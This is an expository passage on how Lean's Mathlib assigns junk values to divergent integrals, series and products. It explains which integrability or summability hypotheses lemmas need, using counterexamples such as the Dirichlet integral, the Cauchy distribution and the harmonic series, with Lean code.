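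Measurable here means "almost everywhere strongly measurable". Mathlib's *almost everywhere strongly measurable functions* explains that such an f is a pointwise limit of simple functions outside a set of measure 0. A bounded function can fail this condition. Let A be a non-measurable subset of [0, 1], and let f be 2 on A and 1 on the rest of the interval. Its values are all between 1 and 2, but its integral over [0, 1] is 0 in Mathlib. Constructing such a set takes the axiom of choice, so a function given by an ordinary formula won't have this problem, but a theorem about an arbitrary f needs measurability as a hypothesis.

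The second condition fails more often in practice. It puts the absolute value inside the integral, so positive and negative parts cannot cancel. Every Riemann integrable function on a bounded interval meets the condition, since it is also Lebesgue integrable, with the same value. The condition fails only for some of the integrals that calculus courses call improper. The integral of 1/√x from 0 to 1 is improper, but |1/√x| has a finite integral, so Mathlib returns the correct value, 2.

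The same conventions apply to integrals over a set. Mathlib's *Functions integrable on a set and at a filter* defines `IntegrableOn f s` as integrability with respect to the measure restricted to s, and `∫ x in s, f x` is the ordinary integral with respect to that measure. The integral is therefore 0 if f is not integrable on s.

Mathlib's *Integral over an interval* defines the integral from a to b, written `∫ x in a..b, f x`, as the integral over (a, b] minus the integral over (b, a]. One of these intervals is always empty, so the formula gives the usual change of sign when the endpoints are swapped. If `f` does not satisfy the corresponding integrability predicate, `IntervalIntegrable`, the integral is 0.

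The junk value 0 replaces the whole integral, including any part that converges. The integral of 1/x over [1, 2] is log 2, about 0.69. Over [0, 1] the integral diverges, so Mathlib gives it the value 0, and the same happens over [0, 2]. The integral from 0 to 2 therefore does not equal the sum of the integrals from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2, and Mathlib's lemma for adding integrals over adjacent intervals assumes that the function is integrable on both.

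### An integral that can be infinite

Lavino (2024, in *Bochner integral*) asked on the Lean community's forum whether the integral of a real-valued function could equal infinity. Sebastien Gouezel replied that the Bochner integral is real-valued by definition, but that Mathlib also has an integral for `ENNReal`-valued functions, which can be infinite.

The lower Lebesgue integral of f, written `∫⁻`, is the supremum of the integrals of all simple functions that lie below f. Both f and the integral take values in [0, ∞], where every set has a supremum, so `∫⁻` needs no junk value for divergence. For example, the lower integral of 1/x over (1, ∞) is ∞.

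The word "lower" matters when f is not measurable. Some sets A in [0, 1] are so irregular that neither A nor its complement contains a measurable set of positive length. The indicator functions of A and its complement each have lower integral 0, but their sum is 1 everywhere on [0, 1] and has lower integral 1. So additivity still needs a hypothesis, though a much weaker one. It is enough for one of the two functions to be measurable.

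For a nonnegative measurable f, the Bochner integral `∫ f` is the lower integral `∫⁻ f` converted to a real number, with ∞ sent to 0 (`integral_eq_lintegral_of_nonneg_ae`). The bound `∫⁻ f ≤ 5` therefore implies that the integral converges, while `∫ f ≤ 5` does not. A bound on the lower integral of a nonnegative function gives the same bound on the Bochner integral with no further hypothesis (`integral_coe_le_of_lintegral_coe_le`), but Mathlib's lemma that the two bounds are equivalent requires `Integrable`.

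### Divergent integrals and convergent ones that still return 0

Mathlib gives the integral of 1/x over (1, ∞) the value 0, where textbooks call it infinite or undefined. No textbook gives this integral a real value, so no textbook equation about its value becomes false. Inequalities and general theorems, however, may become false under this convention.

The integral of sin x / x over (0, ∞), called the Dirichlet integral, is a different case because it has a textbook value, and Lean's value is different. Calculus courses define this integral as the limit of the integral from 0 to R as R grows. The graph consists of shrinking humps that alternate in sign, with signed areas of about 1.85, −0.43, 0.26 and so on. The running total of these areas converges to π/2.

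Lebesgue's definition ignores this cancellation and asks about |sin x / x|. The thread *Why is ∫₀^∞ |sin x / x| dx = ∞?* asks for a proof that this integral is infinite. The standard one adds up the humps:

1. Split (0, ∞) at the multiples of π. On each piece, the integral of |sin x| is 2.
2. On the k-th piece, from (k − 1)π to kπ, 1/x is at least 1/(kπ). So the integral of |sin x| / x over that piece is at least 2/(kπ).
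3. The total is at least (2/π)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...), which is infinite.

The function sin x / x is not integrable on (0, ∞), so Mathlib returns 0 for its integral. This makes a formal statement that the integral equals π/2 false. A statement that it equals 0 would be provable from the junk value, without evaluating the integral.

Mathlib's *Links between an integral and its "improper" version* uses the same function, on [1, ∞), to explain that Mathlib does not define an integral over an unbounded interval as a limit. One reason to prefer the stricter definition is that the order in which we add up the parts of an integral never matters for an integrable function, but can change the value of a conditionally convergent integral. For example, if we integrate sin x / x over [0, ∞) by taking two positive humps for each negative one, the total converges to a number larger than π/2.

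The Fresnel integral, of sin(x²) over (0, ∞), has the same problem. Its textbook value is √(π/8), about 0.63, but Mathlib's is 0. For the integral of 1/x from −1 to 1, we can cut out a small symmetric interval around 0 and let it shrink. The two sides cancel, so the limit is 0. Mathlib also returns 0, but only because 1/x is not integrable there. On [−1, 2], the symmetric limit is log 2, while Mathlib still returns 0.

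In each of these cases, Mathlib gives the correct integral over every bounded piece. The integrals of sin x / x from 0 to R tend to π/2 as R grows, so the correct formal statement is about that limit. The step from the limit to the integral over the whole interval fails. In March 2021, in a thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, Anatole Dedecker posted two lemmas that justify this step under extra assumptions. Both assume that the integrals of f over a growing sequence of sets tend to a number I, and conclude that the integral of f is I. The first also assumes that f is integrable. The second assumes instead that f is nonnegative and integrable on each of the sets. Integrability then follows from the finite limit, because a nonnegative f has no negative values to cancel the positive ones. Neither lemma applies to sin x / x, which is integrable on each interval (0, n] but not on (0, ∞), and which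 changes sign.

In the code below, the theorem `junk_integral` proves that the integral of 1/x over (1, ∞) is 0, with 1/x written as a real power. The last example assumes that sin x / x is not integrable, which is proved on paper above.

```lean
import Mathlib
open MeasureTheory Set

theorem junk_integral : (∫ x in Ioi (1 : ℝ), x ^ (-1 : ℝ)) = 0 := by
  apply integral_undef
  intro h
  have h1 : (-1 : ℝ) < -1 := (integrableOn_Ioi_rpow_iff one_pos).mp h
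  exact lt_irrefl _ h1

example : (∫ x in (0 : ℝ)..1, x⁻¹) = 0 := by
  apply intervalIntegral.integral_undef
  intro h
  rcases intervalIntegrable_inv_iff.mp h with h0 | h0
  · exact zero_ne_one h0
  · exact h0 left_mem_uIcc

example (h : ¬ IntegrableOn (fun x : ℝ => Real.sin x / x) (Ioi 0)) :
    (∫ x in Ioi (0 : ℝ), Real.sin x / x) = 0 := integral_undef h
```

The lemma `integrableOn_Ioi_rpow_iff`, from Mathlib's *Evaluation of specific improper integrals*, states that for t > 0, x^s is integrable on (t, ∞) exactly when s < −1.

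*Integral of vector-valued function against vector measure*, a newer part of Mathlib, covers measures whose values are vectors. It returns 0 unless the function is integrable with respect to the total variation, which adds up the lengths of the vectors. According to the documentation, this excludes some functions with a natural integral. In its example, the measure gives the point n the infinite sequence with 1/(n + 1) in position n and 0 everywhere else. Adding these sequences over all n, in any order, gives (1, 1/2, 1/3, ...), so this should be the integral of the constant function 1. But Mathlib returns the zero sequence, because the lengths 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... have an infinite sum.

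### Which rules need a guard

All the counterexamples in this table are built from 1/x and 1/x², whose integrals over (1, ∞) are 0 and 1 in Mathlib. Integrals are over (1, ∞) unless the table gives another range.

| Law | Guard | Lemma | Without the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∫(f + g) = ∫f + ∫g | f and g integrable | `integral_add` | f = 1/x², g = 1/x: left 0, right 1 |
| if f ≤ g, then ∫f ≤ ∫g | f and g integrable | `integral_mono` | f = 1/x², g = 1/x: left 1, right 0 |
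| if 0 ≤ f ≤ g, then ∫f ≤ ∫g | g integrable | `integral_mono_of_nonneg` | the same |
| if f ≥ 0 and ∫f = 0, then f = 0 almost everywhere | f integrable | `integral_eq_zero_iff_of_nonneg` | f = 1/x |
| if f ≥ 0, then ε · (size of the set where f ≥ ε) ≤ ∫f | f integrable | `mul_meas_ge_le_integral_of_nonneg` | f = 1/x, ε = 1/2: left 1/2, right 0 |
| ∫ from a to b plus ∫ from b to c = ∫ from a to c | f integrable on both pieces | `intervalIntegral.integral_add_adjacent_intervals` | f = 1/x on [0, 1] and [1, 2]: left 0.69, right 0 |
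| if fₙ increases to f, then ∫fₙ tends to ∫f | every fₙ and f integrable | `integral_tendsto_of_tendsto_of_monotone` | fₙ = 1/x up to n and 0 beyond: log n does not tend to 0 |

The addition rule ∫(f + g) = ∫f + ∫g can fail in two ways. If f is integrable and g is not, then f + g is not integrable either, since otherwise g = (f + g) − f would be integrable. The left side is then 0 and the right side is ∫f, so the rule fails unless ∫f = 0. If neither function is integrable, the right side is 0, but f + g may still be integrable with a nonzero integral. For example, on (1, ∞), let f = 1/x and g = 1/x² − 1/x. Then f + g = 1/x², so the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.

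If f and g are nonnegative and f ≤ g, then ∫f ≤ ∫g holds whenever g is integrable, even if f is not. If f is not integrable, its integral is 0, which cannot exceed the integral of a nonnegative function. The inequality can fail for negative functions. On (1, ∞), −1/x is at most −1/x², and −1/x² is integrable with integral −1, but −1/x is not integrable, so its integral is 0.

```lean
-- 1/x² ≤ 1/x on (1, ∞), but the integrals are in the opposite order
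example : (∫ x in Ioi (1 : ℝ), x ^ (-1 : ℝ)) <
    ∫ x in Ioi (1 : ℝ), x ^ (-2 : ℝ) := by
  have h := integral_Ioi_rpow_of_lt
    (show (-2 : ℝ) < -1 by norm_num) one_pos
  rw [junk_integral, h]
  norm_num
```

The fourth row is probably the most damaging in practice, because uniqueness proofs in analysis rely on it. A typical proof shows that the integral of (u − v)² is 0 and concludes that the functions u and v are equal almost everywhere. In Lean, take u = 1/√x and v = 0 on (1, ∞). Then (u − v)² = 1/x is not integrable, so its integral is 0, although u and v differ at every point. Defining the distance between functions as the square root of this integral would put u and v at distance 0. A hypothesis that the integral of u² is at most 1, meant to restrict a theorem to functions of limited size, also admits every function whose square is not integrable.

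### Rules that need no guard

Several of Mathlib's rules for integrals hold for every function, integrable or not. The most useful is that a constant comes out of the integral: ∫(c · f) = c · ∫f (`integral_const_mul`). If f is integrable, this is the ordinary rule. If f is not integrable and c ≠ 0, then c · f is not integrable either, because otherwise multiplying it by 1/c would show that f is integrable. Both integrals are therefore 0. If c = 0, both sides are 0 for any f. The rules for negation and division by a constant hold for the same reason.

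The argument depends on being able to divide by c. This is noted in Mathlib beside the general version, `integral_smul`, which allows c to come from a number system in which every nonzero element has an inverse. For an example where the identity fails, let c and the values of f be pairs of real numbers that multiply componentwise. Take c = (1, 0), which is nonzero but has no inverse, and let f be (1/x², 1/x) on (1, ∞). The second component makes f non-integrable, so ∫f and c · ∫f are both (0, 0). But c · f = (1/x², 0) is integrable, with integral (1, 0). Mathlib has a separate lemma for such number systems that assumes integrability.

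Other rules hold for non-integrable functions because they are inequalities that 0 satisfies. The integral of a nonnegative function is nonnegative (`integral_nonneg`), whether or not the function is integrable. The bound |∫f| ≤ ∫|f| holds for all f, because if f is not integrable, the left side is 0 and the right side is never negative. If |f| ≤ C on the interval from a to b, then the absolute value of the integral over that interval is at most C · |b − a|, even when f isn't measurable.

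Changing a function on a set of measure 0 never changes its integral, because it doesn't affect integrability either (`integral_congr_ae`).

The expectation of a product of independent random variables X and Y is the product of their expectations. Mathlib's version of this theorem used to assume that both variables are integrable. The Lean 3 change *remove integrability assumption in indep_fun.integral_mul* removed this assumption because both sides are zero when it fails. The right side is zero because Mathlib gives a non-integrable variable expectation 0. For the left side, independence implies that the expectation of |XY|, allowing ∞, is the product of the expectations of |X| and |Y|. If one of these is infinite, so is the product, unless the other variable is 0 almost everywhere. In the first case XY is not integrable, and in the second it is 0 almost everywhere, so its expectation is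 0 in both. The theorem still requires independence, as it does in ordinary mathematics.

### The fundamental theorem of calculus

The fundamental theorem has two parts, and the second states that the integral of F′ from a to b is F(b) − F(a). Differentiability of F is not enough for it in Lean. The standard counterexample is

F(x) = x² sin(1/x²), with F(0) = 0.

In Lean the formula alone suffices, because 1/0² is 0 and so F(0) = 0² · sin 0 = 0. For x ≠ 0, the usual rules give

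F′(x) = 2x sin(1/x²) − (2/x) cos(1/x²).

At 0 the slope from 0 to x is x sin(1/x²), which is at most |x| in size and tends to 0. So F is differentiable everywhere and F′(0) = 0, with no junk derivative involved. The problem is the term (2/x) cos(1/x²), which swings between larger and larger positive and negative values as x approaches 0. To show that |F′| has an infinite integral over [0, 1], we don't need to integrate it directly:

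1. For k = 0, 1, 2, ..., let xₖ = 1/√((k + 1/2)π). These points decrease towards 0, and the first is about 0.80.
2. At xₖ the sine is 1 for even k and −1 for odd k, so F(xₖ) is alternately 1/((k + 1/2)π) and its negative.
3. Between xₖ₊₁ and xₖ, the function therefore changes by more than 1/((k + 1/2)π). Away from 0, F′ is continuous, so the integral of |F′| over this piece is at least the size of that change.
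4. The sum of 1/((k + 1/2)π) over all k is infinite, by comparison with 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., so the integral of |F′| is infinite.

Mathlib therefore returns 0 for the integral of F′ over [0, 1], but F(1) − F(0) = sin 1, or about 0.84. As with sin x / x, a calculus student would find the expected answer by taking a limit. The integral from ε to 1 is sin 1 − F(ε), which tends to sin 1 as ε tends to 0.

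A formal version of the fundamental theorem of calculus that assumes only differentiability on the whole line is false, and F is a counterexample. Mathlib's *Fundamental Theorem of Calculus* requires the derivative to be integrable, and its basic lemma, `intervalIntegral.integral_eq_sub_of_hasDerivAt`, has `IntervalIntegrable` as a hypothesis. Textbooks often state this condition too. optpku's *Chap05.section03*, from a Lean version of Jiří Lebl's real analysis textbook, expresses his assumption that the derivative is Riemann integrable as `IntervalIntegrable`. When the textbook states the hypothesis, whoever formalizes the theorem only has to copy it, which is easier than noticing that an unstated hypothesis is missing.

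Continuity of the derivative can replace the integrability hypothesis, since a continuous function on [a, b] is always integrable there. Mathlib's *Fundamental theorem of calculus for C^1 functions* assumes that F is continuously differentiable on [a, b] and has no separate integrability hypothesis. This excludes the counterexample, whose derivative is unbounded near 0. If F is continuous on [a, b] and differentiable inside it, a derivative that never changes sign is also integrable. When F′ ≥ 0, for example, the integral of |F′| is F(b) − F(a), which is finite.

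### Expectations that do not exist

In Mathlib, the expectation of a random variable is its integral with respect to the probability measure, so a variable that has no expectation is given the value 0. The usual example is the Cauchy distribution, whose standard form has density 1/(π(1 + x²)). According to Random's *The Cauchy Distribution*, it belongs to a simple family of distributions for which the expected value does not exist.

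Mathlib's *Cauchy Distribution over ℝ* defines the Cauchy distribution with location x₀, the center of its bell-shaped density, and scale γ, the density's width. It also proves that the density integrates to 1. The expectation is the integral of x times the density. In the standard case, where x₀ = 0 and γ = 1, the integrand is x/(π(1 + x²)). For x ≥ 1 this is at least 1/(2πx), whose integral over (1, ∞) is infinite. The integrand is therefore not integrable, so the expectation in Mathlib is 0.

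Mathlib gives every Cauchy distribution with positive scale an expectation of 0, wherever it is centered. This looks reasonable for the standard Cauchy distribution, whose density is symmetric about 0. But if X has that distribution, the rule E[X + 5] = E[X] + 5 fails, since both expectations are 0. The expectation also jumps at scale 0, where Mathlib defines the distribution as `dirac x₀`, with all its probability at the center x₀. For a distribution centered at 5, the expectation is correctly 5 at scale 0, but it is 0 at every positive scale.

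Markov's inequality, the fifth row of the table, bounds the probability that a nonnegative variable is at least 1 by its expectation. Without an integrability hypothesis, it would be false in Mathlib. If X is standard Cauchy, |X| is not integrable, so its expectation in Mathlib is 0. The inequality would then imply that |X| ≥ 1 with probability 0, but the true probability is 1/2.

The strong law of large numbers says that the average of many independent copies of X converges to E[X] with probability 1. Suppose a formal version assumes that X₀, X₁, X₂, ... are independent, have the same distribution and satisfy E[X₀] = 0, and concludes that their average converges to 0. Independent standard Cauchy variables satisfy all of these hypotheses in Lean, but the conclusion is false:

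1. The average of n independent standard Cauchy variables is again a standard Cauchy variable, for every n.
2. So the probability that the average is larger than 1 in absolute value is 1/2, no matter how large n is.
3. If the averages converged to 0 with probability 1, this probability would tend to 0.

Mathlib's *The strong law of large numbers* has the guard `Integrable (X 0)`, which is enough because the other variables have the same distribution. Informal versions word this condition differently. The lecture notes *Big theorems* require E|X₁| to be finite, which translates almost word for word into a guard. *The Laws of Large Numbers*, an entry in a proof library for the Isabelle proof assistant, introduces its theorem for variables "whose expected value E[X₁] exists". A translator could easily drop that clause in Lean, where it seems redundant because `E[X₁]` is a real number for every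 X₁.

A version that assumes E[X₀] = 3 is correct without the guard, by the nonzero test. Proofs about averages often begin by subtracting the mean to reduce to the case where it is 0. This loses no generality on paper, but in a formal statement it replaces a hypothesis that implies integrability, such as E[X₀] = 3, with E[X₀] = 0, which every non-integrable variable satisfies.

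## Infinite sums of series that are not summable

Mathlib assigns the sum 0 to a series that is not summable, much as it assigns the integral 0 to a function that is not integrable. The harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., grows without bound, so its sum in Mathlib is 0. The alternating harmonic series, 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ..., also has sum 0 in Mathlib, although calculus courses give log 2, or about 0.69. Its partial sums converge only because positive and negative terms cancel, as in the integral of sin x / x, and Mathlib's default sum excludes convergence that depends on such cancellation.

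### HasSum, Summable and ∑'

Mathlib's *Infinite sum and product in a topological monoid* contains the three basic definitions. For a real-valued function f on any index type, they come to this:

- `HasSum f a` means that f has sum a. For every ε > 0 there must be a finite set s of indices such that the sum of f over every finite set containing s is within ε of a.
- `Summable f` means that `HasSum f a` holds for some a.
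- `∑' n, f n`, the notation for `tsum`, is that number a if f is summable and 0 otherwise.

Take f(n) = (1/2)^n, whose sum is 2, and ε = 0.01. The set s = {0, 1, ..., 7} works because f(0), ..., f(7) add up to about 1.992, and adding more terms raises the total but leaves it below 2.

For the alternating harmonic series, no finite set works. The first 100 terms add up to about 0.688. But the definition allows us to add the terms 1/101, 1/103, ..., 1/749 without the negative terms between them. These add up to more than 1, so the total rises to about 1.7. We can do the same after any finite set of terms, because the positive terms alone have an infinite sum.

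A real series is summable exactly when it converges absolutely, that is, when the sum of the |f(n)| is finite. If that sum is infinite, the positive terms or the negative terms have an infinite total, and adding enough of them moves the finite sums away from any proposed value. The equivalence also holds in finite-dimensional spaces, as *Infinite sum over a topological monoid* notes, but not in general. The previous section's series of vectors, with 1/(n + 1) in position n and 0 elsewhere, is summable in the space of square-summable sequences, even though the lengths of the vectors have an infinite sum.

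### Why the default ignores order

This definition was already in Mathlib in Lean 3 and comes from Mario Carneiro's infinite sum in Metamath, another proof system. The definition applies to any index type, including the primes or pairs of integers, and doesn't require ordering the terms.

It also makes rearrangement safe. If we reorder the alternating harmonic series to take two positive terms for each negative one, we get

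1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4 + ...,

which converges to (3/2) log 2, or about 1.04. By Riemann's rearrangement theorem, other orders give any real number we like. Mathlib's `∑'` is 0 for all of them, so its rearrangement lemma, `Equiv.tsum_eq`, needs no summability hypothesis.

### Ordered sums and SummationFilter

Some parts of mathematics need the ordered sum. Kevin Buzzard's example was the series 1 − 1/3^s + 1/5^s − 1/7^s + ..., which number theorists use for s between 0 and 1, where it doesn't converge absolutely. Lee (2024), in *Conditionally convergent series*, proposed adding a second kind of sum to Mathlib. He would have preferred to change `∑'` itself to return the ordered value when there was one, but this would have broken theorems that rely on the junk value 0. For example, the rearrangement lemma would fail because the two orders above would have different sums.

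The discussion then turned to sums over all integers, which have more than one reasonable definition. One option is to add the terms from −N to N and let N grow. Lee objected that shifting the index can then change the value. For example, let f(n) be 1 for positive n, −1 for negative n and 0 at n = 0. Every symmetric sum of f(n) is 0, but every symmetric sum of f(n + 1) with N ≥ 1 is 2.

Carneiro suggested making the choice of finite sets a parameter. A filter describes this choice by specifying which finite sets of indices to use and how they grow. The old definition uses all finite sets, while the ordered sum over the natural numbers uses only {0, 1, ..., n − 1} for growing n. Yury Kudryashov proposed the notation `∑'[f] i, a i`, where f is the filter.

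The feature probably reached Mathlib after August 2025. On the 20th of that month, Hu (2025), in *conditional convergent series in lean*, asked how to define the alternating harmonic sum, and the only reply was a pointer to Lee's thread. Mathlib's *Summation filters* now defines the type `SummationFilter`, with `unconditional` as the default and `conditional` for ordered sums. For the natural numbers, the ordered sum looks like this:

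```lean
import Mathlib

example (f : ℕ → ℝ) (a : ℝ)
    (h : HasSum f a (SummationFilter.conditional ℕ)) :
    ∑'[SummationFilter.conditional ℕ] n, f n = a := h.tsum_eq
```

With this filter, the alternating harmonic series has sum log 2. The harmonic series still has sum 0, because Mathlib also assigns the junk value 0 to ordered sums that don't exist. Whenever the default sum exists, the ordered sum exists and equals it.

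A theorem about an arbitrary filter L needs one more guard, `L.NeBot`. Without it, L could be the trivial filter, for which `HasSum f a L` is true for every f and every a. (For this filter, Mathlib's documentation gives `∑'[L]` the value 1 when infinitely many terms are nonzero. This appears to be a leftover from the version for products, since the definition gives 0.)

### Four series worked out

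The following code checks the values of three divergent or conditionally convergent series under the default filter.

```lean
-- 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... (the term at n = 0 is 1/0 = 0)
example : ∑' n : ℕ, 1 / (n : ℝ) = 0 :=
  tsum_eq_zero_of_not_summable Real.not_summable_one_div_natCast

-- 1 - 1/2 + 1/3 - 1/4 + ...
example : ∑' n : ℕ, (-1 : ℝ) ^ n / (n + 1) = 0 := by
  apply tsum_eq_zero_of_not_summable
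  intro h
  have he : ∀ n : ℕ,
      |(-1 : ℝ) ^ n / (n + 1)| = 1 / ((n + 1 : ℕ) : ℝ) := by
    intro n
    have hn : |(n : ℝ) + 1| = n + 1 := abs_of_pos (by positivity)
    rw [abs_div, abs_neg_one_pow, hn, Nat.cast_add_one]
  have h1 : Summable (fun n : ℕ => 1 / ((n + 1 : ℕ) : ℝ)) := by
    simpa only [he] using h.abs
  exact Real.not_summable_one_div_natCast
    ((summable_nat_add_iff (f := fun n : ℕ => 1 / (n : ℝ)) 1).mp h1)

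-- 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + ...
example : ∑' n : ℕ, (2 : ℝ) ^ n = 0 := by
  apply tsum_eq_zero_of_not_summable
  intro h
  have h1 := summable_geometric_iff_norm_lt_one.mp h
  norm_num at h1
```

The harmonic series starts at n = 0, where the term is 1/0. Lean defines this as 0, so the extra term doesn't affect the result. Mathlib's theorem that 1/n² sums to π²/6 starts at 0 for the same reason. Without the type annotation on n, the terms of 1/n are rounded down to 0, 1, 0, 0, ... and the series converges to 1.

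For the powers of 2, the geometric formula 1/(1 − r) gives −1 at r = 2. There is a well-known argument for this value:

1. Let S = 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + ....
2. Split off the first term. This gives S = 1 + (2 + 4 + 8 + ...).
3. Take out a factor of 2. This gives S = 1 + 2S.
4. Solve for S. This gives S = −1.

In Lean, step 3 is correct, because 2 + 4 + 8 + ... is 0, which is 2 · 0. Step 2 fails, because the left side is 0 and the right side is 1 + 0. Mathlib's lemma for splitting off the first term requires the series to be summable, so it can't be used to justify step 2.

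Mathlib's geometric series lemma assumes |r| < 1 and gives the sum of the powers of r as 1/(1 − r). The formula also holds at r = 1, where 1/0 and 1 + 1 + 1 + ... are both 0, but it fails at every other real r with |r| ≥ 1. At r = −1, for example, the sum is 0 and the formula gives 1/2. The value of a sum can also depend on the type. The sum of the powers of 2 is 0 in the real numbers, but it is −1 in the 2-adic numbers, where high powers of 2 are close to 0 and the series is summable.

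For the constant series 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., splitting off the first term would give 0 = 1 + 0. No other junk value would avoid the contradiction, because S = 1 + S has no real solution.

### Statements that are trivial or false

In Lean, the sum of every non-summable series is rational, because 0 is rational. A formal statement that such a sum is rational is therefore trivial, and a statement that it is irrational is false:

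```lean
-- trivial statement
example (f : ℕ → ℝ) (h : ¬ Summable f) : ∃ q : ℚ, ∑' n, f n = q :=
  ⟨0, by simp [tsum_eq_zero_of_not_summable h]⟩

-- false statement: Lean proves the negation
example (f : ℕ → ℝ) (h : ¬ Summable f) : ¬ Irrational (∑' n, f n) :=
  fun hi => hi.ne_zero (tsum_eq_zero_of_not_summable h)
```

By the nonzero test, a proof that a sum is irrational also shows that the series is summable. A proof that the sum is rational is not enough, because Mathlib assigns the rational value 0 to series that are not summable.

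As with integrals, an upper bound on an infinite sum in Lean doesn't imply convergence. On paper, a series of nonnegative terms whose sum is at most 1 converges, so its terms tend to 0. In Lean, the series whose terms are all 1 has sum 0, so it satisfies the hypothesis, but its terms don't tend to 0.

```lean
-- a bound on the sum does not imply summability
example : ¬ ∀ f : ℕ → ℝ,
    (∀ n, 0 ≤ f n) → ∑' n, f n ≤ 1 → Summable f := by
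  intro h
  have hs : ¬ Summable (fun _ : ℕ => (1 : ℝ)) := by simp
  have ht : ∑' _ : ℕ, (1 : ℝ) = 0 := tsum_eq_zero_of_not_summable hs
  exact hs (h (fun _ => 1) (fun _ => zero_le_one)
    (ht.le.trans zero_le_one))
```

A theorem that gives an upper bound on an infinite sum should therefore also conclude `Summable f`. *Revisiting average case complexity of multilevel syllogistic* (2026) has an example from complexity theory. Its Lean theorem states that there is a positive C for which a certain series is summable and the sum of its terms divided by C is at most 1. Without the summability claim, a divergent series would satisfy the bound for every C.

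### Which rules need Summable

The counterexamples in this table mostly use (1/2)^n, whose sum is 2, and 2^n, whose sum in Mathlib is 0.

| Law | Guard | Lemma | Without the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∑(f + g) = ∑f + ∑g | f and g summable | `Summable.tsum_add` | f = (1/2)^n, g = 2^n: left 0, right 2 |
| if f ≤ g, then ∑f ≤ ∑g | f and g summable | `Summable.tsum_le_tsum` | the same: left 2, right 0 |
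| if f ≥ 0, then every term is at most ∑f | f summable | `Summable.le_tsum` | f = 2^n: the first term is 1, the sum 0 |
| ∑f = f(0) + ∑f(n + 1) | f summable | `Summable.tsum_eq_zero_add` | f = 2^n: left 0, right 1 |
| the partial sums tend to ∑f | f summable | `Summable.tendsto_sum_tsum_nat` | f = 2^n: the partial sums are 2^n − 1 |
| (∑f)(∑g) = the sum over n of f(0)g(n) + ... + f(n)g(0) | f, g and the family of all products f(k)g(l) summable | `Summable.tsum_mul_tsum_eq_tsum_sum_range` | f = 1, −2, 0, 0, ..., g = 2^n: left 0, right 1 |
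| summing a table by rows or by columns gives the same total | the whole table summable | `Summable.tsum_comm` | see below |

The sixth row is the Cauchy product. In its counterexample, the right side is 1, because the sum over n has first term 1 and every later term is 2^n − 2 · 2^(n−1) = 0. The left side is −1 · 0 = 0. Mathlib's *Infinite sum in a ring* explains that the third hypothesis, on the products, doesn't follow from the other two in general. In a normed space, Mathlib has a version that assumes only that the norms of f and g are summable, which always holds for summable real series.

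For the last row, take an infinite table with 1 in every diagonal position, −1 immediately to the right of each 1, and 0 elsewhere. Every row adds up to 0, so the total by rows is 0. The first column adds up to 1 and every other column to 0, so the total by columns is 1. None of these sums is junk, since each has at most two nonzero terms. To guarantee that the two totals agree, the table as a whole has to be summable, not just every row and column. Duchon (2025), in *Splitting an infinite sum into an infinite sum of sums*, wanted a theorem with exactly this hypothesis, and Kenny Lau pointed him to `Summable.tsum_prod_uncurry`.

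Some Mathlib lemmas have stronger hypotheses than they need. The lemma `Summable.tsum_le_of_sum_range_le` states that if a series is summable and every partial sum is at most c, then the infinite sum is at most c. For real series, the summability assumption is redundant. If the series is not summable, its infinite sum is the junk value 0, and c is at least 0 because the partial sum with no terms is 0.

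Another example comes from an August 2025 thread in the Zulip Chat Archive. Matthias Liesenfeld asked for a lemma that the sum of f(k) over k ≥ n equals the sum of f(k + n) over all k. Jireh Loreaux's proof assumed that f is summable, because it used a lemma for splitting off the first n terms. But the identity holds for every f, because the two series have the same terms apart from added zeros, so either both are summable or neither is.

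### Rules that hold for every series

A constant factor can be moved outside a sum even if the series is not summable, just as it can be moved outside an integral. For every real series f, ∑(c · f) = c · ∑f (`tsum_mul_left`). Mathlib's proof uses the same argument, that for c ≠ 0 either both series are summable or neither is. This requires division by c, so the rule can fail in a ring where some nonzero elements have no inverse. One example is the integers modulo 4, where 2 · 2 = 0, with the discrete topology, in which a series is summable only if finitely many of its terms are nonzero. The series 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 + ... is not summable, so its sum is 0, and 2 times that sum is also 0. But if we first multiply each term by 2, we get 2 + 0 + 0 + ..., whose sum is 2. For general rings Mathlib has `Summable.tsum_mul_left`, which assumes that f is summable.

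A few other rules hold because 0 satisfies them. If every term is nonnegative, so is the sum. In a noncommutative ring, an element that commutes with every term also commutes with the sum, because every element commutes with 0.

### Sums that can be infinite

Every series in `ENNReal`, the nonnegative reals extended by ∞, is summable. Adding more terms never lowers the total because no term is negative, so the finite sums converge to their supremum, which may be ∞.

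```lean
example (f : ℕ → ENNReal) : Summable f := ENNReal.summable

example : ∑' _ : ℕ, (1 : ENNReal) = ⊤ :=
  ENNReal.tsum_const_eq_top_of_ne_zero one_ne_zero
```

The lemmas for adding sums, comparing them and changing the order of summation therefore need no summability hypothesis in this type. For example, splitting off the first term of 1 + 1 + 1 + ... gives ∞ = 1 + ∞, which is true.

The first Borel–Cantelli lemma shows why the type matters. It states that if the probabilities of events A₀, A₁, A₂, ... have a finite sum, then with probability 1 only finitely many of them occur. Suppose a formal version uses real-valued probabilities and assumes that their sum is at most 10. Let Aₙ be the event that the n-th toss of a fair coin is heads. Each probability is 1/2, so the real sum is 0 and the hypothesis holds. But with probability 1, infinitely many tosses come up heads. Mathlib's version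 takes probabilities in `ENNReal` and assumes that their sum is not ∞.

As with suprema, the conversion to `ENNReal` has to come before the sum. A divergent series sums to ∞ in `ENNReal`, but converting that ∞ to a real number gives 0 again. Using `NNReal`, Mathlib's type of nonnegative reals without ∞, doesn't help, because a divergent sum there is also 0.

### Infinite products

Mathlib defines infinite products in the same way, with `HasProd`, `Multipliable` and `∏'` in place of `HasSum`, `Summable` and `∑'`. The junk value is 1 instead of 0, since 1 is the product of no factors. So 2 · 2 · 2 · ... equals 1 in Lean. Just as a sum other than 0 must exist, a product other than 1 must exist. "The product is 3" therefore implies that the product exists, while "the product is 1" and "the product is at most 5" do not.

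An infinite product that tends to 0 has the value 0 in Mathlib, and this value is not junk. For example, the product (1/2) · (1/2) · (1/2) · ... exists and equals 0 in Mathlib, although many textbooks say that it diverges to 0. The product 0 · 1 · 2 · 3 · ... also exists and equals 0, because every finite product that includes the first factor is 0. Without that factor, the product 1 · 2 · 3 · ... grows without bound, and Mathlib gives it the junk value 1.

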